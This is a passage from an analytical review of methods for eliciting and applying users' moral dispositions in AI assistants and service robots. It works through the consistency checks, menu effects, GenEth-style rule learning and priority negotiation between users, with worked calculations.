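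The Wikipedia result suggests that people weren't simply choosing the most flattering answer. Alfieri and colleagues don't report how many would help the clerk.

The designers meant some scenarios to bring out one particular consideration, and concluded that these worked as intended. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The fruit scenario was supposed to bring out respect for the law, which averaged 4.04 among the people who refused, but personal experience averaged almost as much, at 4.01. Among the 14 people who would keep quiet about the lie, consequences for themselves averaged 4.36, as the designers had hoped, but personal experience averaged slightly more, at 4.43.

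Personal experience scored high almost everywhere, which Alfieri and colleagues concede makes it uninformative. They planned to split it into the gratification people get from a choice and how that choice makes them look to others. The 2026 model still gives it a single score, but makes two smaller changes, broadening respect for the law to social norms and moving it from fourth place to third.

The trial tested whether the scenarios and scores behaved as the designers expected. It did not test whether the answers predict what people do, although concern about this was the reason for abandoning the earlier questionnaire.

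### The recorded disposition

In the formal model, an answer consists of an action and four scores for the user's reasons. If the answer passes a check, the system stores a disposition of this form:

setting, {available denotations} ↦ chosen denotation

For someone who would take the fruit, the record is

private park, {(1, 4, 1, 3), (5, 2, 5, 4)} ↦ (1, 4, 1, 3)

In words, when this person is in a setting like the private park and can choose between an action with the scores (1, 4, 1, 3) and one with the scores (5, 2, 5, 4), they are disposed to choose the first. The record does not mention taking anything, because Donati and colleagues leave out the concrete action so that a system can apply the record to other actions with similar scores.

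Unlike the if-then of ordinary logic, the arrow ↦ allows one extra fact to reverse a choice. In ordinary logic, "if the gate is open, I go in" implies "if the gate is open and a sign asks people to stay out, I go in", but people don't reason like that. The model also allows an extra option to reverse a choice. Someone may choose the apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but the peach when there is no pear. Economists call these menu effects, and many theories of rational choice rule them out. Donati and colleagues allow them because they want to record what people actually choose.

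The system does not record the user's own reasons. Suppose one person takes the fruit because they are hungry, and another because they grew up in a village where everybody did. If both pass the check, the system stores the designers' scores for both, so their records are identical. The questionnaire was meant to collect reasons that would reveal the preferences behind an action, but in the model those reasons only determine whether the answer is kept.

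### The consistency check

The check is meant to remove answers whose reasons don't fit the action. In the 2024 version, Donati and colleagues left this to an "oracle", a function they assumed to exist but didn't define. It would accept a person who helps the clerk and scores the effects on others high, and reject one who helps but scores those effects low. They couldn't define it because of the "direction" of an action. "Yes" is the considerate answer at the post office but not in the park, and a program can't tell this from the text of the questionnaire.

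In the 2026 version, designers score each possible answer separately, including "no". A program can then compare the user's reasons with the designers' scores for the chosen action, using a standard measure called the Jaccard–Ruzicka index:

similarity = (sum of the smaller scores) / (sum of the larger scores)

For each of the four considerations, the program takes the smaller of the two scores and adds these up, then does the same with the larger. Identical scores have a similarity of 1. An answer passes if

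similarity > 1 − ε

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, is the tolerance. Donati and colleagues work through the case of a fruit-taker, with ε = 0.3:

| | Others | Self | Norms | Experience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's reasons | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | |
| Designers' scores | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | |
| Smaller | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Larger | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The similarity is 9/12 = 0.75. This is more than 0.7, so the system records the disposition.

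Elsewhere in the paper, they imagine someone who helps the clerk for the reasons (5, 2, 2, 5), and they also give the designers' scores for helping, (5, 2, 4, 1). They never compare the two, so the following calculation is not theirs, though all the figures are:

| | Others | Self | Norms | Experience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's reasons | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | |
| Designers' scores | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | |
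| Smaller | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Larger | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

The similarity is 10/16 = 0.625, so with the same tolerance the system discards the answer. It would learn that one user is disposed to take fruit but learn nothing about the user who helps. This is awkward because Donati and colleagues introduce the helper as someone we can expect to help again in similar situations. A tolerance above 0.375 would keep the helper's answer. The 0.3 was only an illustration, but they don't explain how to choose a better value.

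The scale also causes problems. Its lowest score is 1, so even the most opposed answers possible, four 1s against four 5s, have a similarity of 4/20 = 0.2, and any tolerance above 0.8 accepts every answer. A tolerance of ε = 0 accepts no answers, because the similarity would have to be greater than 1, though Donati and colleagues describe it as accepting only perfect matches. A tolerance of 0.05 would accept only perfect matches, since the closest imperfect match has a similarity of 19/20.

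These problems are easy to fix, but the result also depends on how the designers number the answers. If they had numbered the same five options from 0 to 4, the fruit-taker's similarity would be 5/8 = 0.625, and the system would discard that answer as well.

High scores also make it easier to pass the similarity check. A bored user who refuses the fruit and then ticks 5 for everything has a similarity of 16/20 = 0.8 with the designers' (5, 2, 5, 4). The system would keep this answer and discard the helper's, even though the helper gave it more thought.

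### Whose scores?

The check treats the designers' scores as the correct description of an action. Donati and colleagues say they assume an objective map only to simplify the presentation, and that in practice people could have individual maps. But the assumption makes a large difference to the results.

The designers' scores are hardest to defend for personal experience. Designers can reasonably guess the norms in a post office, but they can't know whether helping a clerk fits the experience of a user they have never met. They gave personal experience a 1 and the helper gave it a 5, which accounts for four of their six points of disagreement. Without that score, the helper's similarity rises to 9/11, or about 0.82, and the answer passes easily. In the trial of the questionnaire, the published averages for personal experience were all above 4, so a designer who gives it a 1 will probably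 disagree with most users.

The user and the designers may be scoring different things. Donati and colleagues suggest that the helper's 5 reflects some gratification she expects from helping, which sounds more like a consequence for herself. Users also rated how much a consideration weighed on their choice, whereas the designers score how far the action complies with it. Someone might agonise over the law, take the fruit anyway, and truthfully report that the law weighed heavily. The designers would score compliance as 1, and the check would count the user's truthful answer as inconsistent.

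The check is in tension with the project's purpose, because Alfieri and colleagues wanted to avoid measuring people against a "predetermined model" of moral conduct. The check allows for different choices, such as taking fruit, but it does measure people's reasons against such a model. People with unusual reasons would be the hardest for a personal assistant to predict without a record.

Giving each user an individual map would solve this, but users would have to score every action in every setting, which is far more work than answering thirteen questions. The check would then test users' consistency with themselves instead of their agreement with the designers.

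### What people say and what they do

Even if the system keeps an answer, it may be a poor guide to what the person would do, partly because the wording of the question can affect it. In the original fruit question, Alfieri and colleagues asked "Do I go in and steal some?", and 86% said no. Donati and colleagues changed "steal some" to "grab one", and they acknowledge that "messy line" in the post office scenario is loaded as well. They call the change innocuous because they don't use any experimental results. It could matter to anyone who does use the results, since the 86% were answering a question about stealing.

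The kind of question also affects people's answers. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some judged whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they found acceptable. The questionnaire asks what people would do, which is the right question for a machine that acts on their behalf. But a setting with no variable for whether the clerk is a friend could omit something that changes a person's answer.

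People may also be wrong about what they would do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found that real moral decisions could dramatically contradict the choices people made in hypothetical scenarios. When the researchers added more context to the scenarios, the hypothetical answers moved closer to real behaviour.

This suggests that a questionnaire should describe its scenes in more than a few lines, but the designers would then also need more variables. Suppose people help the clerk because the description mentions his shaking hands. If the setting contains only "chaotic situation", the system will record a disposition to help in chaotic situations.

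Other evidence on whether hypothetical answers predict behaviour is mixed, according to *Beyond Trolleyology*, which discusses dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. One reason may be that many studies measured the answer and the behaviour only once each, and a single measurement contains a lot of error. The thirteen scenarios are open to the same criticism, since the user answers each one once.

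Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much difference this makes. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared in every session. The patients and their features were reordered each time so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition.

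When almost everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. In the larger experiment, with 82 people, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial questions, they gave a different answer about 10 to 18% of the time across the two experiments. They changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult. Wrong clicks don't explain these changes, because the larger experiment asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

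Choosing who gets a kidney is very different from deciding whether to help in a post office, so the percentages may not apply here. But the pattern is a problem for any system that asks each question only once. A single answer is least reliable on questions where people disagree, and those are also where an assistant is most useful, since otherwise it could do the same for everyone. Asking several times would help, and would also give a rough measure of the strength of a disposition, which the model's records currently leave out.

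### Learning from role-playing games

*An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025), which shares an author with the 2026 paper, takes a different approach that uses no variables or scores. The researchers had people play a game and then asked a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to work out what they were like. They argue that fixed categories remove the context that gives a choice its meaning.

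Ten people aged 21 to 66 played the game in two groups, with a researcher running it. The game had eight scenarios about digital privacy and a final one about a data breach. In the first scenario, an apparently official institution invites the players to enter a prize draw for a free trip, and they choose whether to give their details, give a secondary email address, or decline. Players kept diaries of their choices, feelings and disagreements, and could ask ChatGPT for advice. Afterwards, they discussed how the game compared with their own lives.

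The researcher put all this into a table for each player, together with field notes. De Ninno and colleagues gave the tables to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, along with background material on anthropology, and asked it to write a profile of each player. A few days after the game, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get half off at a bar. The model had to predict their answers:

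| What the model had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Full tables and anthropological material | 80% |
| Full tables only | 70% |
| Yes-or-no game choices and anthropological material | 63% |
| Yes-or-no game choices only | 41% |

The bottom row is the closest to a questionnaire, and its predictions were worse than a coin toss. The stories seem to account for most of the difference in accuracy. For example, one player refused to report a scam to the police in the game, and later explained that the authorities had ignored a similar report in real life. A yes or no answer would not have recorded this reason, and a score of 5 for personal experience would have recorded very little of it.

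The experiment was very small, though. Each percentage comes from 100 predictions, all on one topic, about ten people from a similar cultural background. The players discussed their decisions before making them, so some of what the model learned about a person may have been about the group. The ten test questions may also have been easier for GPT to answer because it drafted them, though the researchers then edited them. The players only said what they would do, and the model predicted their questionnaire answers, so the results don't show that the profiles would predict conduct any better than those answers do.

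The method is also slow, since a researcher needs a couple of hours to run each game and longer to write up the tables. De Ninno and colleagues think software could eventually take over the researcher's part. In *Serious games for ethical preference elicitation*, Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) present another game, which they describe as more engaging than a questionnaire.

Someone would still have to decide how a machine should use the result. One of GPT-4o's profiles describes a player as "situated between digital competence and moral vulnerability". A language model can turn that description into a prediction and give reasons for it, but the player would struggle to say whether the description was wrong. The record for the fruit-taker is much cruder, but it specifies what the person would choose, so the person can disagree with it.

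## Choosing an action from recorded dispositions

A recorded disposition covers one setting and one set of options, but a digital assistant will mostly face situations that nobody asked its user about. Donati and colleagues use the term *manifestation mechanism* for the procedure that gets from the records to an action. It takes everything the system has recorded about a user, the present setting, and the actions now available, and it returns one of those actions. It identifies actions by their denotations, the four scores from 1 to 5, so its last input is really a set of denotations. We can call this set the *menu*:

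records, (setting, menu) ↦ chosen denotation

If exactly one record has the same setting and the same menu, the mechanism returns the choice in that record. For example, suppose a user said they would take fruit from the private park and is now at a private park with an open gate, nobody around, and the same two options. The mechanism returns (1, 4, 1, 3), and the machine looks up which available action has those scores.

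Exact matches will be rare. The 625 possible denotations make 195,000 different menus of two actions, and five true-or-false facts make 32 complete settings. Even with only two actions and five facts, there are more than six million possible situations, and the questionnaire covers thirteen of them. Real situations will cluster around a few familiar kinds, but a difference of one point in one score prevents an exact match, and so does a blank, for example when the machine can't tell whether anybody is watching.

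For all other cases, Donati and colleagues list several possibilities without committing to any. The machine could do nothing or choose at random. It could use a record whose menu has only some of the present options, or one whose menu has all of them and more. If several records are eligible, it could use the one with the closest setting or menu. Designers, or users setting up their own assistants, would decide. The researchers haven't tested any of these possibilities, but their examples show where most of them go wrong.

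### Doing nothing and choosing at random

In the paper's example of a new situation, an assistant manages its user's place in an electronic queue. It can swap the user's place with that of a person in a wheelchair, or do nothing. Doing nothing is a choice to keep the user's place. An assistant that did nothing whenever it lacked a record would therefore treat all its users as people who don't swap, including those who would gladly have done so.

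Choosing at random avoids this bias. With two options, a random choice is right half the time on average, whatever the user is like, so a more elaborate rule should do better than that. But an assistant that chooses at random might give up its user's place on Monday and keep it on Tuesday, in identical circumstances, and be unable to explain the difference.

The list leaves out asking the user. The dialogue system Eva asks for confirmation when it is unsure of a user's plan, and an assistant could do the same when no record fits. The answer would give it a new record. Asking is surely the best fallback when there is time, but an assistant that asks about everything saves its user little trouble.

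### Records with a smaller menu

Suppose a user's record shows that they would help the post office clerk rather than leave. Now the same scene comes up, but the user could also fetch the manager. Every option in the record is still available, so the machine may use the record, and it returns "help". But the user may prefer to fetch the manager. Even someone with consistent preferences can change their choice when a better option is added.

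Adding an option can also change which of the existing options a person chooses. For example, someone who chooses a peach over an apple might choose the apple when a pear is also available. A machine with only the record for the apple and the peach would still choose the peach.

Experiments on sharing money suggest that this matters for moral choices too. *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* (Cox, List and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. In an earlier study by List, 71% of people gave something when they could give the stranger up to $5. In another group, who could also take $1 from the stranger, only 35% gave something. If the two groups were otherwise alike, more than a third of people would give in the first game but not in the second. A machine that used these people's choices in the first game to act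 for them in the second would give money on behalf of all of them.

### Records with a larger menu

Using a record with more options looks safer. If a user preferred helping to everything on a long list, they should still prefer it when the list gets shorter, as long as helping is still on it. Economists call this the contraction property. Cox and colleagues give Amartya Sen's version, which for a person who always picks a single option comes to this:

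If the person chooses x from G, and F is a subset of G that contains x, then the person also chooses x from F.

The larger-menu rule fails in the fruit example. The person chooses the apple from G, which contains the apple, the peach and the pear, but chooses the peach from F, which contains only the apple and the peach. A machine with only the record for G would wrongly return the apple for F. The rule is therefore safe only if removing unchosen options never changes a choice, and the model allows such changes.

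Cox and colleagues tested the contraction property with 306 people, who each divided $30 with a stranger in two games. In one pair of games, the person started with $19 and the stranger with $11. In the wider game, the person could give up to $8 or take up to $8, and in the narrower game they could only take. If the property holds, removing the chance to give shouldn't affect anyone who wasn't going to give. But among the 99 people who played a wider game and its take-only version, the average amount they kept rose from $19.63 to $20.53 when they couldn't give. Some of this rise may come from people who gave in the wider game and took in the narrower one, which doesn't violate the property because their first choice was no longer available.

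Cox and colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge an action partly by its alternatives. Giving a stranger $4 out of $10 seems generous if you could have given nothing, but it is the most selfish option if the rules require you to give at least $4. They therefore keep the contraction property only where removing options leaves a *moral reference point* unchanged. This point depends on what each person starts with and, roughly, on the least that each could end up with. A designer could similarly use a record from a larger menu only when the options missing from the current menu are neither the kindest nor the most selfish. The machine would then need to identify the kindest and most selfish options, which may not be possible from the model's score for effects on others.

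Changing an option that hardly anyone chooses can affect which of the other options people choose. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) asked 51 students to choose among three rescue plans after a hurricane. In one question, one plan had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and another had a 30% chance of saving 33. The third was a slightly worse version of one of these, such as a 40% chance of saving 22. Most students made the same choice whichever plan the third one resembled. But when students switched between the two main plans, about four times in five they favoured the one with the worse version beside it.

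In a later experiment with 475 people, Hao and Lewis found similar reversals when people chose which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail. They found none when people weighed the price of a laptop against how well its maker paid the workers, perhaps because most people had a clear favourite. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that adding irrelevant options to a dilemma about pushing a heavy person to their death raised people's ratings of pushing, and that moral philosophers were as susceptible as anyone else. The larger-menu rule is therefore probably reliable when a user strongly prefers one option, but much less reliable when two options are close.

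The smaller-menu and larger-menu rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a user is recorded as taking the peach from a menu of an apple and a peach, but the apple from a menu of an apple, a peach, a pear and a plum. If the present menu is an apple, a peach and a pear, the smaller recorded menu gives the peach and the larger one gives the apple. Each recorded menu differs from the present one by a single fruit, so the machine can't choose between the records by counting differences.

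### The closest setting

Donati and colleagues state the two rules about menus without mentioning settings. If the scores matched, a record from a park could determine what an assistant does in a hospital. Settings matter only when more than one record is eligible, and the machine could then use the one with the closest setting.

To measure closeness, they suggest the *Hamming distance*, which is the number of facts on which two settings differ. Suppose a user has answered two variants of the fruit question and is now in a third situation. The facts about the gate and the fruit are the same throughout:

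| | Private property | No one observing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record | false | true | take the fruit |
| Second record | true | false | don't take it |
| Present setting | true | true | ? |

Each record differs from the present setting by one fact, so both have a Hamming distance of 1 and the machine has no reason to prefer one record over the other. A person who knew the user might do better, because they might know why the user refused the second time. If the user refused because the park was private, the user will refuse now, and if it was because people were watching, the user will take the fruit.

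The Hamming distance counts "private property" and "no one observing" equally, although in the model "private property" also lowers the social-norms score for taking the fruit. A rule that compares menus could still detect this difference, because the lower score changes the menu. But it would not detect a fact that changes what people do without changing any of the scores.

There is some evidence that ownership deserves extra weight. In a study by Korenok and others that Cox and colleagues describe, people chose how to divide $20 with a stranger. The possible divisions were always the same, but the starting point varied. The stranger ended up with $4.05 on average when the chooser started with all the money, and $6.31 when the stranger did. In Cox and colleagues' own experiment, however, a similar change made a difference of only 12 cents, which could easily be chance.

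A designer could give each fact a weight, but the right weights will differ from person to person, and thirteen answers are very few to estimate them from. Even if the designer assigns no weights, the choice of facts affects how much each consideration counts. Two of the five facts about the park concern the gate, so the gate can count twice as much as who owns the fruit.

Blanks also make it hard to measure the distance between settings. The post office setting has four facts and the park has five, with none in common. If the machine ignores any fact that is blank for either setting, the distance between the post office and the park is 0, as if they were the same place. If it counts each of those facts as a difference, the distance is 9. For richer descriptions of settings, Donati and colleagues suggest using programs that look for analogies. Such a program might recognise that a ticket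 machine and a booking website are both ways of managing a queue.

### The closest menu

The wheelchair example shows why a machine would need to compare scores as well. Donati and colleagues give swapping places the scores (4, 4, 4, 5) and doing nothing (4, 4, 2, 2). They then suppose that, in a similar recorded setting, the user chose an option that resembles swapping over one that resembles doing nothing, so the assistant swaps. But they don't give the scores of the recorded options, so they assume the resemblance that a real machine would have to find.

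Helping the post office clerk seems a natural record to try, since it also involves a queue and somebody who needs help. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's scores and the similarity index from its consistency check:

| | Others | Self | Norms | Experience | Similarity to helping the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the clerk | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | |
| Swap places | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 11/18 = 0.611 |
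| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9/15 = 0.600 |

Swapping narrowly wins. It has the same scores as doing nothing for effects on others and on the user, so the comparison between them depends only on norms and personal experience, which favor different actions. Helping the clerk complies with norms as much as swapping does, but its score of 1 for personal experience is closer to that of doing nothing.

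This small margin depends on scores that the designers could easily have set differently. If they had given helping the clerk a 3 for norms instead of a 4, doing nothing would win by 0.643 to 0.556, and the assistant would not make way for a person in a wheelchair even though its user helps clerks. If they had given helping the clerk a 2 for experience instead of a 1, the two options would tie at 0.667.

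The result is clearer if we replace the designers' scores with the reasons the paper's imaginary helper gave for her choice, (5, 2, 2, 5). Swapping then has a similarity of 0.722, and doing nothing has 0.625. The system discards those reasons after checking them, although here they would have been a better guide than the scores it keeps.

To compare whole menus, a machine has to pair up their options. Donati and colleagues suggest "some elaboration" of the similarity index but don't say which. One simple way is to try every pairing and keep the one with the highest average similarity. The fruit menu is the only one in the paper with scores for both recorded options, and it gives these similarities:

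| | Take the fruit (1, 4, 1, 3) | Don't take it (5, 2, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap places | 0.529 | 0.737 |
| Do nothing | 0.615 | 0.556 |

The best pairing matches swapping with leaving the fruit alone, and doing nothing with taking it. So a user who leaves the fruit alone will give up their place, and a user who takes it will not. This result is much clearer than the one from the post office, but it isn't obviously better. Someone who picks an apple through an open gate may be very considerate towards people in wheelchairs. The menus match because the pairs have similar scores for norms and experience, and neither score reflects whether a case concerns a disabled person or a piece of fruit.

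The 2024 version of the model handled new situations by category, without measuring distances. Donati and colleagues sorted scenarios into 16 categories by which of the four considerations each was meant to bring out, and applied a preference from one scenario to all the others in its category. The post office scenario was meant to bring out effects on others, and the park scenario was meant to bring out respect for the law. Anyone who took the fruit counted as "law defying" if their reasons fitted.

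This is simple, but the categories are very broad. Secretly raising your own exam grades would presumably fall into the same category as taking the fruit. In the trial of the questionnaire, about twelve people would have taken the fruit, but only five would have changed their grades. A system that predicted the second answer from the first would therefore have been wrong about at least seven of the twelve.

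### Two actions with the same scores

Whichever rule the machine uses, the result is four scores, which identify an action only if no two available actions share them, as the model assumes. Suppose there is also a parent with a crying baby in the queue, and swapping with either person scores (4, 4, 4, 5). The mechanism returns these scores, which don't determine whom the machine should swap with.

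The menu would also list two options instead of three, because two of the user's options have the same scores. The machine could then treat a record with two options as an exact match, and that record may give the wrong answer if the user is subject to menu effects.

The machine could break the tie at random, which would be harmless if the two actions were morally equivalent. But actions with the same four scores can still differ morally. Offering the place quietly and announcing the offer to the whole room could easily get the same scores, yet the person in the wheelchair may well consider only the quiet offer to be kind.

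### Learning the rule from cases

Donati and colleagues plan to have a program learn the mechanism from a user's records using inductive logic programming, so designers may not have to choose a rule by hand. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which presents a tool for modelling and learning legal decisions, defines this technique as learning logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Unlike deduction, which works out what follows from given rules, it looks for rules that would explain the examples. Each recorded disposition would serve as an example, and the background knowledge could include facts like "a fence is a kind of access control".

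Researchers in machine ethics have used the technique for many years. Anderson, Anderson and Armen applied it in a system called MedEthEx to a type of medical dilemma in which three duties could combine in 18 ways. Four cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that builds a principle in conversation with an ethicist.

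GenEth describes each action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties, using whole numbers that can be negative. In one domain, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. The duties at first are to prevent collisions, to stay in lane and to respect the driver's autonomy. The program then learns as follows:

1. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone.
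2. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's, which gives (0, 0, 2). The principle must accept this difference and reject its opposite, (0, 0, −2).
3. The program starts with a principle that accepts everything, and raises the minimum for each duty until it rejects what it should. It arrives at "one action is preferable to another if it is at most one point worse for autonomy".
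4. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist prefers to take control, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). The principle wrongly rejects this, so the program revises it.
5. The new principle accepts an action if it is at least one point better at staying in lane. It also accepts an action that is at most one point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy.

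Another case, about a driver speeding to a hospital, added duties to obey the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm. After six cases, the principle had five alternative conditions.

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This result is slightly weaker than it looks, because 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one ethicist had worked on the project and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed with 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

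The driving principle also has a serious gap. It counts an action as preferable if it is at least one point better at either staying in lane or preventing harm. If a driver can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving the lane, swerving and staying in lane each count as preferable to the other, so the principle treats them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything, and expect further cases to refine the principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) later applied the same general approach to a simulated robot and a physical one.

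A user's records would leave gaps like this too. Suppose GenEth's method had only the fruit-taker's answer to learn from. Taking the fruit is worse than leaving it on every score except consequences for the user, so the only principle the method could learn is "prefer an action if it is at most one point worse for me". Swapping places and doing nothing score the same on consequences for the user, so both actions satisfy this principle and the assistant still can't choose between them. That seems to fit the evidence better than the result from comparing menus, where the same answer counted as a reason not to make way for a wheelchair.

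Rules of this kind are easy to inspect because, as Anderson and Anderson point out, a system can trace each part of a principle back to the cases that produced it. An assistant could therefore tell its user that it gave up their place because of what they said about the post office, and the user could object that the cases are different.

GenEth also reports a contradiction when ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores. The ethicist then has to add a new feature or widen the scale. An assistant could use this method to discover that its settings lack a variable for fallen fruit. But ethicists can discuss a case until they agree, whereas a single user sometimes gives different answers to the same question for no particular reason. If a program treated every such change as evidence of a missing feature, it would add distinctions that the user doesn't make.

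Menu effects would be harder to learn. GenEth's principle compares two actions at a time, and the result doesn't depend on what else is available. A mechanism that chose this way could never switch from the apple to the peach because the pear was gone. To learn such a switch, the program would need rules that refer to the whole menu and answers from the same user about several versions of each menu. The questionnaire doesn't collect those answers.

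## Conflicts between people, and limits a disposition may not cross

A delegate can follow one person's dispositions faithfully and still come into conflict with somebody else. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can serve only one person at a time and uses both people's moral preferences to decide whom to serve. In the main example, the robot is guiding Alice to a bathroom in a shopping mall when Bob interrupts and asks for the pharmacy. Alice has a small child and is in a hurry, and Bob is elderly.

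Each user has an *ethical profile*, a stored record of how that person ranks moral considerations in a given context. In this case, the considerations are dispositions to let certain people go first, which users rank from 1 to 5:

| Give precedence to... | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
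| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Users also tell the robot which of these conditions currently apply to them, and the robot can infer some from its sensors. To score a person's claim from a particular user's point of view, it adds up that user's ranks for the person's conditions:

| | Alice's claim | Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|
| By Alice's ranks | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
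| By Bob's ranks | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

Alice has the stronger claim under both her ranking and Bob's, so the robot continues to the bathroom. Bob has little reason to object, because he himself ranked small children above old age. The ranks also apply to everyone, so Bob can't give elderly people precedence only when he is the elderly person.

A profile like this doesn't require matching a new scene to an old record, because a rank for elderly people applies whenever an elderly person is present. But it can only determine who has priority.

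### Taking turns to make offers

The robot doesn't simply compare the totals. It negotiates with itself, making offers for each person in turn. The person who interrupts goes first, with an offer that reveals one of their conditions. The robot then calculates

U = (score of the offer) − (the other person's own full score)

using the other person's ranks for both scores. Let i be the number of conditions in the offer, and n the number that the other person has. On the other person's behalf, the robot will

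- accept if U > 0,
- reject if U ≤ 0 and i < n, and make a counter-offer that reveals one more condition, or
- quit otherwise.

If it quits, it falls back on a default such as first come, first served.

When Bob interrupts, the first offer is that he is elderly. By Alice's ranks, this scores 2 against her 7, so the robot rejects it and makes an offer for Alice. If it reveals her small child, that scores 5 against 4 by Bob's ranks, and Bob gives way. If it reveals her hurry, that scores only 3 against 4, but Bob has no other condition to offer, so the robot quits. Alice keeps the robot either way, but in the second case only because she was there first.

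The order matters more if Alice interrupts. If the robot mentions the child first, it switches to Alice. If it mentions the hurry first, the negotiation fails and it keeps serving Bob, even though both people's ranks put Alice first. Reichert and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but it follows from their printed rule.

They don't specify an order either. The robot could start with whichever condition the person making the offer ranks highest, which works for Alice's child. But suppose Alice has a health condition instead of being in a hurry. She ranks health conditions 5, so the robot reveals hers first. Bob ranks them only 3, so the robot quits before it gets to the child. The full scores would have favoured Alice by 8 to 4 on Bob's ranks and 9 to 2 on Alice's.

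It isn't clear why a single robot should reveal conditions gradually. Gradual disclosure protects privacy when two machines negotiate, since neither learns more than it needs to, but this robot holds both people's data from the start. Reichert and colleagues say that working step by step makes the decision easier to explain. Comparing the full scores would surely be just as easy to explain, and the result wouldn't depend on the order in which the robot reveals conditions.

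Full scores would still leave one awkward case, in which each person would let the other go first. Suppose Alice has only the small child and Bob has only a health condition, but Alice ranks health conditions above small children and Bob ranks them the other way round. Under the printed rule, the first offer wins, and the person who interrupts always makes it. The robot therefore abandons whoever it is serving, and that person could then interrupt and win it back. In the tests, the outcome never depended on who interrupted, so presumably no two test users would each have let the other go first.

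Reichert and colleagues ran those tests with ten fictional users and a simulated robot. Ten users make 45 pairs, and either member of a pair can interrupt the other, which gives 90 cases. The robot did what the researchers expected in all 90, but they had worked out the expected outcomes by hand from the same profiles, so the match shows only that the program follows its rule correctly. The tests didn't address whether real people would consider the decisions fair. The robot took about 1 to 1.6 seconds to decide with up to 100 dispositions per user, about one second of which it spent preparing to handle the second person's data.

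### Two robots and one lift

The procedure adapts an earlier one for two robots. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes two robots, each pushing a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport, that reach a lift with room for only one robot and its passenger. Without exchanging profiles, each robot reveals its passenger's conditions one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and the other scores them by its own passenger's ranks.

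A robot with nothing left to reveal sends an empty offer and keeps receiving offers, and the negotiation fails only when both sides have nothing left to reveal. Each side therefore receives the other's full claim before the negotiation can fail. The printed rule for the single robot lacks this safeguard, which would have prevented the failures above.

Memon and colleagues tried this on two real robots with ten invented passengers. Every pair negotiated four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital, where the robots met in a narrow corridor. They agreed in 77.8% of the airport runs and 73.3% of the hospital runs, in 0.67 seconds on average. In the other runs, neither passenger's profile favoured giving way, so the robots would need a default rule.

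Passengers can rank the same consideration differently in different places, and for 16 of the 45 pairs the result changed between the airport and the hospital. One of the invented passengers, also called Bob, doesn't give way to an injured athlete at the airport but does at the hospital, where Bob ranks injured people 3 instead of 1. As with the single robot, the researchers compared the results with outcomes they had worked out from the profiles, none of which came from real users.

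### Adding up claims

Both systems add ranks together, so two weak claims can outweigh a strong one. In the mall example, Alice ranks health conditions 5, higher than anything else, and ranks being in a hurry and having crowd anxiety 3 each. By Alice's ranks, someone who is in a hurry and has crowd anxiety scores 6 and goes ahead of someone with a health condition, who scores 5.

Alice may not have meant this. A ranking shows which considerations matter more, but not how much more, and adding the ranks treats them as amounts. Adding the ranks also makes the result depend on how finely the designers divide up people's needs. In the airport example, Bob counts both as "elderly" and as having "age-related health issues", so Bob could get points twice for much the same thing.

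People can also win by claiming needs they don't have. If the Bob in the mall falsely added a health condition and a disability, Bob's claim would beat Alice's by 9 to 7 on Alice's ranks and by 10 to 8 on Bob's own. Reichert and colleagues reduce this risk by having the robot verify some emergencies. It could scan a boarding pass to check that someone is about to miss a flight, but it would struggle to verify crowd anxiety in the same way. Reichert and colleagues otherwise assume that users cooperate, and leave dishonest users to future work.

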